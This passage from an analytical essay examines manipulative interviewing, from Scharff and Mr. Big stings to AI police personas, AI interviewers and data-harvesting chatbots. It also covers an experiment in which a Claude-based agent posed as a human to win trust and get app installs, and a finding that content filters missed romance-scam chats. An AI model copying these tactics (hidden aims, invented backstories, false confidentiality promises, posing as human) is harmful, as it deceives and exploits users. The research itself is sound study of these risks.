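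The technique also distorts a source's idea of how much he has given away. If he mentions 12 facts and thinks the interrogator already knew nine, he will believe he has revealed three. If the interrogator knew only four, the source has revealed eight.

In the first experiment on the technique, *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, researchers gave 93 people information about a planned terrorist attack and told them to reveal neither too much nor too little. This resembles the position of an informant who wants something from the police but doesn't want to betray his friends completely. Luke (2020) combined the experiments that followed over about a decade in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*. The technique drew out more new information than direct questioning. It also made the interviewer seem more knowledgeable and led people to underestimate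 how much they had revealed.

Luke cautions that many questions remain open. The sources in the first experiment were role-playing with facts they had just been given, so they had no comrades to protect, no memory of real events to search, and no chance of being unsure of the truth as a witness can be. That uncertainty matters because Scharff's favourite tactic was to state an answer and wait for agreement, which is risky for the reason the Warwick experiment showed. Scharff's pilot corrected him because he knew the right answer, but a prisoner who had only heard rumours about the ammunition might have agreed.

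### Hiding an aim behind a known role

One defence of Scharff is that his prisoners knew he was an enemy interrogator who would be clever about getting information. A captured pilot who forgot this had let his guard down. Poker players, likewise, don't complain that their opponents conceal their cards. On this view, knowing someone's role is enough, because a person who knows it can expect strategy.

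This works well for Scharff's silence about which fact he was after, as it does for a PEACE interviewer who holds back a fingerprint. But Scharff also misled prisoners about how much he knew, and a prisoner decides what is safe to say partly by estimating what the other side already knows. Under the working definition, this is manipulation, because it gets round the prisoner's reasoning by giving him a false belief. It also fails the disclosure test, because a pilot who heard "I am pretending to know this so that you will fill in the gaps" would stop talking.

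Scharff did not necessarily act wrongly by the standards of his trade. His technique is humane compared with beating prisoners, and, as Klenk points out, manipulation is not wrong by definition. The technique is harder to justify when police use it on their own informants, who are supposed to be on the same side. One of the handlers Nunan's team interviewed said that he checks how many people know a piece of information before anyone acts on it. If only the informant knows, a raid could expose him. An informant who doesn't realize what he has revealed can't warn his handler of that danger, so using the technique on him makes him less safe.

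A chat agent could easily copy Scharff's technique. The insurer's agent might remark to the woman with the flooded kitchen that hoses like hers usually drip for a year before they burst. She might reply that hers had dripped only since the spring. She would know she was talking to her insurer, but she would think she had defended herself against an exaggeration and not realize she had given the insurer the fact it was missing.

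### "Mr. Big" and a life built by the police

York University's *Revisiting “Mr. Big” Confessions* (2014) calls the Mr. Big operation a peculiarly Canadian invention. Police use it when they suspect someone of a serious crime but lack the evidence to charge him. Luther, Snook and Moore explain that police begin by watching him to learn how he lives and who his friends and family are. Undercover officers then befriend him and recruit him into a fictitious criminal gang. Eventually he meets its boss, Mr. Big, who wants him to confess to the crime as proof of his loyalty. By 2008, police had used the technique more than 350 times, according to LawNow.

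The RCMP, Canada's federal police force, says it works because suspects "feel comfortable in disclosing certain past activities". Luther and colleagues agree that it can secure confessions, but they call the tactics psychologically invasive and manipulative and think this may make the confessions less reliable.

The leading case concerns Nelson Hart, whose twin daughters drowned in a lake in Newfoundland. He gave differing accounts of what happened, and the police did not have enough evidence to charge him. Two years later, they began a Mr. Big operation that put him through 63 staged scenarios in four months (Canadian Lawyer, 2014).

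Hart was unemployed, living on welfare and socially isolated. The officers gave him money, a lavish lifestyle and friendship. After two months he was telling two of them that he loved them. One officer begged him to be honest with the boss, Mr. Big. When Hart denied killing his daughters, Mr. Big dismissed the denial as a lie, so Hart had to confess or lose everything as a liar. He confessed and later re-enacted the drownings on video. A jury convicted him of two murders.

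Mr. Big rejected a denial and rewarded an admission, just as an interrogator does in the Reid technique, but the suspects stood to gain different things. Parker, in Nebraska, wanted a terrible week to end, while Hart wanted his best four months in years to continue and did not think confessing would harm him.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In Canada, the Crown must ordinarily prove that a confession to the police was voluntary, but only if the suspect knew he was talking to someone in authority. In *R. v. Hart* (2014), the defendant thought he was talking to a gangster. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to extend that rule, or the right to silence, to undercover operations. Justice Moldaver, writing for the majority, noted that trial judges had rarely excluded Mr. Big confessions, and he proposed a new two-part rule.

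The first part requires a judge to presume that a Mr. Big confession is inadmissible unless the Crown shows that its probative value probably outweighs its prejudicial effect. Probative value is how much the confession helps to prove the crime, which depends on its reliability. Prejudicial effect is the harm that hearing about it could do to a fair trial.

Moldaver reasoned that confessions are normally believed because people seldom make false statements against their own interests. A Mr. Big operation removes this reason, because the suspect confesses to get something they badly want. The judge therefore looks at the circumstances, such as how long the operation lasted, what the officers offered, whether they made threats, how close the relationship had become, and the suspect's age and mental health. The judge also considers whether the confession is detailed, leads to new evidence, or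 includes facts that the police had not made public, all of which make it more reliable. The more doubt the circumstances raise, the more support of this kind the confession needs.

The prejudice arises because the Crown, to explain the confession, must tell the jury that the accused was eager to join a gang and committed what he thought were real crimes for it. The accused must then offer the unattractive defence that he only lied about a murder to impress criminals. A long operation can also distract the jury from the original crime.

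Hart's confessions failed this test. His descriptions of the drownings were inconsistent, and no other evidence confirmed them. He had also allegedly confessed earlier, while he and an officer were boasting about violence, but that confession was unrecorded and contained almost no detail, and he denied making it. The Supreme Court of Canada excluded all three confessions, which were the only substantial evidence against him.

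The confession in the companion case to Hart's was much stronger. *Big is Back* (2014) recounts how a man named Mack told undercover officers that he had killed his roommate, why he had done it, and where to find the remains, which he had burned to ashes. The court upheld his conviction. The officers had deceived Mack about who they were as thoroughly as Hart's had, but a suspect who confesses falsely to please his friends can't guess where the body is. A bare confession to Mr. Big does little to distinguish the guilty from the innocent, but a fact that only the killer is likely to know is strong evidence however the officers obtained it.

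### Reliable but still abusive

The second part of the rule lets judges exclude even a reliable confession when police conduct amounts to an abuse of process, meaning that it offends the community's sense of fair play and decency. This is meant to prevent police from doing whatever they like to a suspect as long as his confession proves reliable, for example by leading them to the body. Moldaver admitted that the abuse of process doctrine had so far given suspects little protection in Mr. Big cases, and told trial judges to scrutinize the operations more carefully.

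He treated coercion as the main limit. Inducements are acceptable in themselves, but police may not overcome a suspect's will. If they use or threaten violence, the court excludes the confession, no matter how reliable it is. He also thought it highly problematic to exploit vulnerabilities such as mental illness, addiction or youth. He declined to give a precise formula for these limits because the operations vary too much.

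This leaves a large grey area, which includes befriending lonely suspects. Hart's isolation made the friendship so powerful, yet an officer who befriends a lonely man has not threatened him, and the man may feel that he is acting entirely of his own will. Iftene and Kinnear, in *Mr. Big and the New Common Law Confessions Rule*, include protecting suspects from abuse by the state among the aims of the Hart decision, alongside reducing the risk of wrongful convictions. The reliability test does much more to prevent wrongful convictions than to prevent abuse. A guilty suspect whose only friends turn out to be police officers cannot complain that his confession was unreliable, but they have still used him in a way that most people would find cruel. Even if this was justified in order to catch a murderer, as the court in effect decided with Mack, it was still manipulation.

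The cost of officers' time used to limit such operations. Staging sixty-three scenarios takes a cast, cars and a lot of overtime, so police could build a false social life for only a few suspects. Software might remove this limit.

### AI personas for sale

In April 2025, 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* described Overwatch, a product that the New York company Massive Blue sells to American police. The reporters relied mainly on public records. Massive Blue advertises "lifelike virtual agents" that talk to suspects by text and on social media. Its stated targets include human traffickers and drug dealers, but "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists, who may not have committed any crime, also appear in the documents.

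Police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for the technology. Liberty Nation puts the contract with Pinal County, Arizona, at $360,000 for up to 50 personas, while Criminal Legal News puts it at nearly half a million dollars. 404 Media found no known arrests from the technology as of summer 2024. Criminal Legal News reports that the county's sheriff had made none after six months of use, although officers were following a lead in an arson case. A deputy sheriff told a public hearing that he couldn't go into detail without tipping off "the bad guys", and Massive Blue gave reporters a similar answer, so outsiders can't judge the product's value.

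The idea has continued to spread. KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a company was offering AI personas to police departments across the country. But the documented cases since then mostly involve a person using AI to look like someone else. Police in Connecticut have used AI to make undercover officers look like minors, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026) summarizes an affidavit about a Michigan arrest in which an officer used an AI-generated photo to pose as a 15-year-old boy on a dating app but wrote the messages herself.

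There is good evidence that police have bought software to befriend suspects, but very little evidence about the results. Language models can keep up a friendly conversation for weeks, as criminals who use them in romance scams have found. Overwatch's weak record may reflect an early product, poorly chosen targets or secrecy, and later versions may do better.

### Where the four questions disagree

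Applying the four questions to these practices gives a less tidy result than ranking them by how much they hide.

| Practice | Does the person know who is asking and why? | Are the stated consequences true? | Does friendliness favour truth or agreement? | Can the person refuse freely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling informants | Yes, apart from cover stories | Usually | Truth, unless the informant is eager to please | Mostly, but less so once he depends on the handler |
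| Scharff technique | Knows who, but not what he wants | He can't tell what he has given away | Truth if he knows the facts, agreement if he is unsure | A prisoner can stay silent but can't leave |
| Mr. Big | No | No | Agreement, since Mr. Big dismisses denials | In theory, at the cost of his friends and income |
| AI persona | No | Probably not | Unknown | Usually, by not replying |

Scharff's prisoners knew exactly who he was, but they were locked up. A protester who gets messages from an AI persona is deceived about who is contacting her and why, though she can end the conversation by putting down her phone. The persona is the milder case if judged only by freedom to refuse, but she has no reason to refuse as long as she thinks she is chatting with another student. The first question therefore has some priority over the fourth, because people who don't know who they are dealing with can't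 make much use of their freedom to leave.

Hart and Mack show that the first and third questions can also have different answers. Both men were wrong about who their friends were, but only Mack's confession was credible. Whether someone discloses information is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true, and its truth is an equally poor guide to whether that person was treated fairly. An organization that checks only the accuracy of what its agent collects would have found nothing wrong with how Mack was treated.

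Canadian police have to defend a Mr. Big confession before a judge, and a missing recording counts against them, as it did in Hart's case. An AI persona could make the judge's review easier, because software can keep every message. Criminal Legal News asks whether detectives could leave some exchanges out of the record, or avoid mentioning that an AI produced the lead. If they can, a defendant might never learn that the friend who got him talking was a machine, and no court could consider whether that was fair.

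## AI interviewers with open and hidden aims

Police personas like Overwatch hide that they are software, but many AI interviewers introduce themselves as AI. Companies use these interviewers to screen job applicants, and researchers use them to conduct more interviews than they could on their own. Even when an agent discloses that it is an AI, people may still have little idea how their answers might count against them.

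### A job interview with Anna

The largest experiment on AI interviewing took place at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that the firm randomly divided 67,056 job applications into three groups. Human recruiters interviewed the first group, an AI voice agent named Anna interviewed the second by phone, and applicants in the third could choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and the results of a language and reasoning test.

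Applicants who had no choice of interviewer received an invitation from a recruiter that did not mention AI, so those assigned to Anna found out only when the call began. Anna introduced itself as the firm's AI recruiter and asked whether they had a couple of minutes to chat. It explained that a human would review the recording and make the final decision, and asked whether that sounded OK. This is close to the "engage and explain" stage of PEACE, but the script did not offer a human interviewer to anyone who objected. Applicants ended about 5% of the AI interviews because they did not want to talk to an AI. Others may have disliked talking to an AI but continued because they needed the job.

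When the firm offered applicants a choice of interviewer, 78% of those who made one picked Anna. Convenience probably explains part of this, since Anna could call whenever it suited the applicant, while a human interview depended on when a recruiter was free. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says the attraction of AI is that it's "always available".

People can also decline without saying anything. In an experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, and only 1,108 completed it. Some of the others may have objected to the AI, but many may have had other priorities.

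Anna collected more information than the human recruiters, covering an average of 6.8 of the 14 topics in the firm's interview guide, compared with their 5.5. This was partly because recruiters more often ended an interview early when an applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the office. Applicants also asked Anna fewer questions. Jabarian and Henkel treat this as a good sign, because applicants who asked human recruiters more questions were less likely to get an offer. But an applicant who asks fewer questions may learn less about the job.

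The additional information seems to have been useful. Of all applicants assigned to Anna, 9.7% received a job offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a recruiter. Applicants assigned to Anna were also more likely to start the job and still be in it a month later (5.4%, compared with 4.6%), so the additional offers do not seem to have gone to people who merely interviewed well. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the workers hired were no less productive. These outcomes are indirect evidence about the accuracy of the answers, since an applicant can exaggerate and still be a good employee.

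Anna achieved this without being unusually charming. In a follow-up survey, which only 14% of recipients completed, applicants found the conversation with Anna less natural than one with a recruiter, but about as comfortable and as stressful. Fewer of the applicants Anna interviewed reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by recruiters). As in the experiments on how interviews begin, good questions seem to have mattered more than a warm manner.

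*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cautions that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the experiment ended, but the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

Anna's introduction also left out how applicants' answers could count against them. The interview guide includes a question about whether applicants expect to return to school. Someone might say yes to sound ambitious, without knowing that recruiters may end an interview over conflicting school plans. Human recruiters used the same guide, so the AI did not create this problem. The firm could largely solve it by having every interviewer explain the reason for the question.

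### AI interviewers in research

People usually lose less by refusing a research interview than by refusing a job interview. Anthropic (2025) used its language model, Claude, to interview 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. It recruited them through crowdworking platforms, where people can easily pick another task. Each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and participants agreed beforehand to let Anthropic analyse their answers and publish the transcripts.

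Many participants were frank even though they knew what the interview was for. In the general sample of 1,000 workers, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker recalled saying nothing when a colleague expressed hatred of AI, and added, "I don't tell anyone my process". People also criticized AI to the AI interviewer. A chemical engineer complained that AI panders to users and changes its answer depending on how they phrase a question. However, anyone who minded publication had probably declined to take part.

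Frank answers can still be inaccurate. In the interviews, 65% of people said AI mainly helped them do their work, while 35% said it mainly did the work for them. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations found a nearly even split. The two groups may have differed, but interviewees may also have described their habits as they would like them to be.

The design also risked leading questions, because Anthropic gave the interviewer its hypotheses about each group of workers. Human researchers reviewed the interview plan beforehand, but Claude improvised its follow-up questions. Publishing the transcripts was a good safeguard, because outsiders can check whether those questions pushed people towards an answer.

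Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes a much larger round of interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. On one help page, Anthropic says it uses such interviews to improve its models and services as well as for research. On another, it tells participants that it may share their data with outside researchers or journalists, depending on the choices they make during the session. It may also combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Few people would guess this last use from the questions alone, so an interviewer should mention it before the interview begins.

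Smaller projects have built more elaborate interviewers. Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs*, tested one with 246 people, who generally found its questions relevant and engaging. It ran on the researchers' own computers, so nobody had to send private answers to an outside company. It also estimated each person's expertise and adjusted the difficulty of the next question accordingly. The estimates exactly matched separate reports of expertise 79% of the time.

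The first question in this system also tests what the person knows, much as the small talk in a Reid interview lets the interviewer see how a suspect normally behaves. The purpose here is far more benign, since the test spares beginners from questions that would confuse them. Most people would probably continue the interview if they knew about the test, which is a good reason to tell them.

*GUIDELLM* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that interviews people for their autobiographies. Its design was inspired by PEACE, a police interviewing framework, and by motivational interviewing. One part of the system steers the conversation, another summarizes earlier sessions, and a third responds to emotion. A separate model estimates what the person is feeling and how strongly, so that the interviewer can comfort someone who is upset.

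None of these parts is responsible for explaining the interview's purpose. That matters little for an autobiography, where the purpose is obvious. But an insurer that adapted the design for claims interviews would have an interviewer with the friendliness of PEACE but without the explanation that helps make it fair.

The project also produced a small piece of evidence that a more comforting interviewer can gather less information. In an automated test, the system interviewed a language model that played Barack Obama and answered from his memoir. The system covered 86% of the important events, compared with 57% for Llama 3 70B, an ordinary language model given the same job. However, another AI, acting as judge, usually rated Llama 3 as more comforting. The simulated Obama had no feelings to comfort, so this is weak evidence about people.

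### Four ways to ask for personal details

All of these interviewers served projects that people had knowingly joined. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a chatbot collects personal details without disclosing that aim. The researchers, from King's College London and a university in Valencia, recruited 600 people online and analysed data from 502, excluding those who failed attention checks, hardly used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire.

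The researchers told participants only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. Each participant talked to one of 12 bots, assigned at random, and could discuss anything. Each bot used one of four strategies and one of three language models: small and large versions of Llama 3, and a small model from Mistral.

The benign bot only chatted. The direct bot asked for personal information at every turn. The user-benefit bot answered the person's question or fulfilled a request before asking for personal information. The direct and user-benefit bots were open about wanting this information, but not about why.

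The reciprocal bot also helped first, but it added friendly remarks around its questions. It was instructed to respond with empathy and emotional support, acknowledge the person's feelings as valid, and avoid judging. It was also instructed to tell short, relatable stories about other people's experiences and assure users that what they said was confidential. For example, if a user was worried about changing jobs, the bot might say that the worry made sense, mention another person who had faced the same decision, and then ask what kind of work the user did.

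Each part of this strategy gives the person a different reason to talk. Empathy and validation make it less embarrassing to admit something. A story about somebody else makes it feel natural to offer one in return, although the bot gives up nothing by telling it. The assurance of confidentiality, unlike the other parts, is a factual claim about where the information will go, and it is a lie if the bot belongs to someone collecting personal data for their own use.

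| Strategy | Personal details obtained | Trust | People with confirmed false answers (40 in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fewest | Baseline | 3 |
| Direct | Most, about equal with user-benefit | Lower than benign and reciprocal | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, about equal with direct | Lower than benign | 17 |
| Reciprocal | More than benign, fewer than the other two | No significant difference from benign | 4 |

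The direct and user-benefit bots both obtained significantly more information than the reciprocal bot. The paper's abstract calls social strategies the most effective, which is misleading if it refers to the amount of information obtained. The reciprocal bot was the most effective only in that it got significantly more than the benign bot without seeming less trustworthy.

It also asked for personal information about as often as the other two data-collecting bots, according to the researchers' coding of the conversations. Friendliness therefore did not increase the number of details people gave, but it seems to have changed how they felt about being asked and how honestly they answered.

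People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct bot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit bot. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one said of the direct bot. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal bot. One participant noticed that it was asking for personal information but felt reassured by its politeness and kindness, even though these didn't indicate who would receive the information.

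### Fewer answers, but truer ones

Zhan and colleagues asked people whether they had given false information, then checked a sample of their answers against the records of the website where they had signed up. They confirmed false answers from 40 people, 33 of whom had talked to the direct or user-benefit bots. Some were open about it, such as the person who gave the name Josh and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons".

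The researchers could check only basic facts such as age and country, and only when someone had mentioned them, so the count of 40 people doesn't show how often participants lied. People also had few chances to lie to the benign bot, which seldom asked for anything. The reciprocal bot is a fairer comparison with the other two because it asked about as often as they did. It had four confirmed cases, compared with 16 and 17, and people who talked to it were less likely to report giving false information.

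It is unclear which bot obtained the most true information, because the researchers counted personal details with software that did not distinguish a real name from an invented one. The direct bot may have obtained the most even after excluding its false answers. But someone who needs to rely on each detail would have good reason to prefer the reciprocal bot.

The reciprocal bot does well on the third of the four questions, whether friendliness favours truth or agreement. Unlike the chatbot that gave witnesses false memories, it did not lead people to accept falsehoods. But accurate answers are what a data thief wants. The bot fails the first two questions because it conceals its purpose and makes a promise that its owner does not intend to keep. Giving a false name was a sensible defence against a stranger who asked too many questions, and the friendly bot persuaded people to drop that defence.

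The trial can't show whether this effect came from the reciprocal bot's sympathy or its false promise of confidentiality. If it came mainly from the promise, the result is mostly evidence about lying, and a sympathetic bot that made no false promises might have obtained fewer honest answers. Participants also found the reciprocal bot's questions more relevant, which may have contributed. The user-benefit bot, for example, asked one person who wanted career advice for a name and age, when the person had expected questions about skills. Comparing groups with and without the promise, while keeping the questions equally relevant, would help separate these explanations.

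The researchers came close to running the disclosure test when they explained the study's real purpose after the chat and let people withdraw their data. None of the 98 exclusions they list was for withdrawal, so few people seem to have objected strongly enough to withdraw. But by then participants knew that a university had their details and had promised to protect them. To test disclosure properly, researchers would have to tell people before the chat that the bot was designed to collect their personal details, and see how many still answered.

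### A conversation compared with a form

Zhan and colleagues also asked 50 other people to fill in an optional web form, supposedly to make a later chat more personal. Only 12 (24%) gave any personal information. In the two chatbot groups that the researchers chose for comparison, over 90% did (39 of the 40 people who talked to the user-benefit bot and 40 of the 43 who talked to the reciprocal bot). Both bots used the larger Llama model, with which they had been most successful.

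People also gave much richer answers in conversation than on the form. One person volunteered "I like country music" on the form, while someone who asked the reciprocal bot for honeymoon advice told it that the couple had met at 16 and that a parent still disapproved of the relationship. It would be hard to design a form that asked for this without seeming rude, but the person shared it when the bot asked a friendly question about how they had met.

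Friendliness probably doesn't explain the gap between 24% and over 90%, because the user-benefit bot did slightly better than the reciprocal one. The form had a button for continuing without giving any information, but the chat did not, and ignoring a question can feel impolite even when a machine asks it. People in the chat were also already getting help with something they cared about, while people filling in the form had received nothing yet. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the form or the bots, but the gap is too large for differences between the groups to be a likely explanation.

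An insurer that replaces its claims form with a chat should therefore expect customers to reveal more, regardless of how the agent behaves. On a form, the woman with the flooded kitchen might have left the box marked "other relevant information" empty and never mentioned the hose. The agent could restore some of her freedom to leave things out by telling her which questions she must answer for the claim to proceed and which she can skip.

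The bots in the trial ran on models far weaker than current ones. The largest of the three obtained significantly more information than the other two. Participants were more likely to feel that it asked for too much, partly because it often asked several questions at once, but they did not rate it a greater privacy risk. The small Mistral model often stopped asking after the first few exchanges. Newer models follow instructions better and might avoid both mistakes, so the trial may underestimate what such a bot could do now.

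### A chatbot that claims to have had the same problem

Some participants disliked the reciprocal bot's stories, which they called "inauthentic" and "unnecessary". Zhan and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated bot could leave the stories out for such people. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the stories more detailed and more personal.

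Their system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, first asks what is worrying the user. It then generates five characters who differ in details such as age or profession, each with a background and a story about overcoming the same worry. The user reads the profiles and picks a character, and the chatbot talks as that person. A student who is anxious about a career in AI research might choose a 26-year-old computer science graduate who struggled to find a research job without a higher degree.

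They base their argument for doing this on research into peer support, in which people who have been through a difficulty help others who are facing it. Shared experience can give people hope and make them feel less alone. People tend to like those who resemble them, and to reveal more about themselves to someone who has revealed something first. An earlier experiment found that people do this even with a computer. Oh and colleagues argue that without such a connection, users of a support chatbot may find it impersonal, hold back what matters or give up on it.

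They tested the system on conversations about careers and work. They recruited 210 people and analysed data from 170, after excluding those who failed an attention check or strayed from their stated concern. One group talked to the invented character, another to a chatbot without a persona, and a third to a chatbot that made brief, general remarks such as "I've felt that too". Rapport was lowest without a persona, higher with the general remarks and highest with the character. People also found the conversation with the character more engaging and, most clearly, more relevant to them.

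Shared experience may not explain all of the improvement, because only people in the character group could choose whom they talked to, and choosing may itself make someone like the conversation more. People also rated the chat immediately afterwards, so a higher rapport score does not show that they received better advice or felt less anxious a week later.

The main objection is that the shared experience never happened. In an example from the paper, the chatbot tells a stressed user that it once felt overwhelmed at its own job and that short outdoor walks helped. The user may well know that a chatbot has never had a job, but she could still take the story as evidence that walks reduce stress. The advice may be sound even though the chatbot made up its support for it. Under the working definition, this is manipulation if the user takes the story as evidence, because it gives her something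 false to reason about.

The argument from peer support strengthens the objection. A former patient gives other patients hope because she really recovered. If she had made up her illness, they would have no reason for that hope, even if they felt better while listening to her. An informant's handler who invents children at least has a safety reason for hiding his real ones, but a chatbot has no private life to protect.

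A defender could answer that users know the character is fictional, since they have just watched the system offer five profiles that all share their problem, and that people draw comfort from novels. This defence is reasonable if the system labels the profiles as invented and users keep that in mind. But novelists don't usually tell a reader that the hero has solved her particular problem and recommend that she do the same. Someone who is upset may also struggle to remember that a sympathetic graduate is made up.

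The experiment could have tested this by telling some users, just before the chat, that the system had invented the character and its past. If they felt as much rapport as the other users, the method would pass the disclosure test. The comparison with general remarks doesn't address the problem, because a chatbot's "I've felt that too" is also untrue, only less specific.

Real stories would avoid the objection. A chatbot could describe how a real person dealt with a similar problem, if that person had given permission, and make clear whose story it was. The insurer's agent could tell the woman that other customers have found it helpful to photograph a flooded room before cleaning it, if that is true. It should not claim that its own kitchen flooded last year. Real stories would sometimes fit the user's situation less closely than invented ones, but the user could treat them as some evidence.

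### Five days of advice

A chatbot can also seem close to someone without inventing a past, by remembering what she has told it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how this affects people. They recruited 992 people to ask a language model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship.

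The model started afresh every day for one group, received a summary of all the person's previous conversations for another, and received a profile of the person for a third. The profile was based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality, which the researchers had presented to everyone as an eligibility check. At the end of the study, they explained what they had done and offered to delete people's data.

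Repeated conversations did more than personalisation to change how close people felt to the AI and how competent and useful they found it. Memory therefore does not necessarily explain every sense of closeness, since an agent that retains nothing between conversations can still become familiar.

Personalisation affected how people shared information and responded to advice, but the effects differed between the remembered conversations and the questionnaire, so it is hard to say simply that personalised models make people reveal more. Akbulut and colleagues also report that seeking advice from AI can influence people's willingness to seek it from other humans. They describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which access to past chats led people to see an AI more as a friend than as a tool, but had no effect on their social and emotional health.

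The two kinds of personalisation also raise different questions of fairness. Someone who hears an AI refer to yesterday's conversation can usually tell how it knows. If it draws on a questionnaire that she filled in for another reason, she may think it is unusually perceptive. Similarly, if the insurer's agent had read the woman's past claims and remarked that she must be exhausted after last year's burst pipe, she might mistake this for insight. Before asking about the hose, the agent could show her what it has on record, which would also let her correct any mistakes.

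## AI agents that pose as friends in romance scams

Unlike the researchers who built the reciprocal chatbot, criminals who befriend people online don't tell them afterwards what the friendship was for. In a romance-baiting scam, someone meets an attractive stranger by text, grows close to them over weeks or months, and then takes their advice to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Nobody seriously defends these scams, so they are a good case for studying what makes trust-building manipulative and whether an observer could recognize the manipulation from the conversation.

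### Trust-building as a separate job

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. He had four days to make each victim fall in love. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, reports that he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift while supervisors with electric batons patrolled the desks. The software he worked with used American AI models.

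Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, describe how scam centres divide the work. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. Low-level workers contact victims and build trust, then must hand the conversation to senior staff, who take the money.

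In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contacting victims and building trust. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general. One division is weak evidence for that, although 127 of the insiders described a similar hierarchy and handover. One worker who had made victims believe they could have a family together said, "I do not know how they cheat the money", so the people who befriend victims may know little about the theft.

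Workers also drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts, and concentrate on those who seem lonely and trusting. Baier had qualities like these in mind, since a lonely person would become more guarded if they learned that a new friend had picked them for their loneliness.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a centre that had fully automated trust-building. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, but that may no longer be true. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated online environment and estimated that moderately sized open-source models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90%.

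### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel's team also tested whether an AI could build trust by itself. They recruited volunteers, mainly through a university, for what they said was a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed plans adapted from real scammers' playbooks, although the conversations stayed platonic. Thirty-two people began the study and 22 finished it.

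On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. The human suggested a puzzle app, while the AI suggested a productivity app that its character claimed to have helped a friend improve.

Participants then rated how much they trusted each partner, and the AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007). Its advantage was clearest on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner. The difference on reliability, such as keeping promises, was not statistically significant. One participant called the AI "a very good listener", and another said it was "almost addictive".

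The AI also persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, while the human persuaded 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but don't report a test. Since everyone received both requests, the evidence for a difference comes from people who installed only one of the apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time. If just one person installed only the human's app, that figure would rise to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

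The comparison was also uneven. One app may have been more appealing than the other. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their job, so they lacked a scammer's experience and fear of punishment. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, perhaps because it was more eager to chat. Both partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants good reason to trust any app they suggested. Willingness to install an app is weak evidence of how many people would hand over their savings.

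The study is small, but it shows that an AI can keep up a false human identity for a week with people who were probably more used to technology than most victims, and earn at least as much trust as people following the same plan. It can't show how often such an agent would succeed, or whether it would outdo an experienced criminal. The models are also old by now, so the study may understate what current ones could do.

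### Why content filters missed the scam

AI companies offer developers content filters, programs that check messages for harmful material. For ethical reasons, the team could not send real scam conversations to outside companies, so they used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long scam conversations. Experts on these scams checked 40% of them for realism. The team then ran three filters on every message and counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it set off the filter. They did the same with three other kinds of conversation, using 250 of each.

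| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers put the detection rate at zero rather than 18.8%, because they read the flagged romance-baiting conversations and found that every flag was a mistake. In one case, OpenAI's filter classified a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

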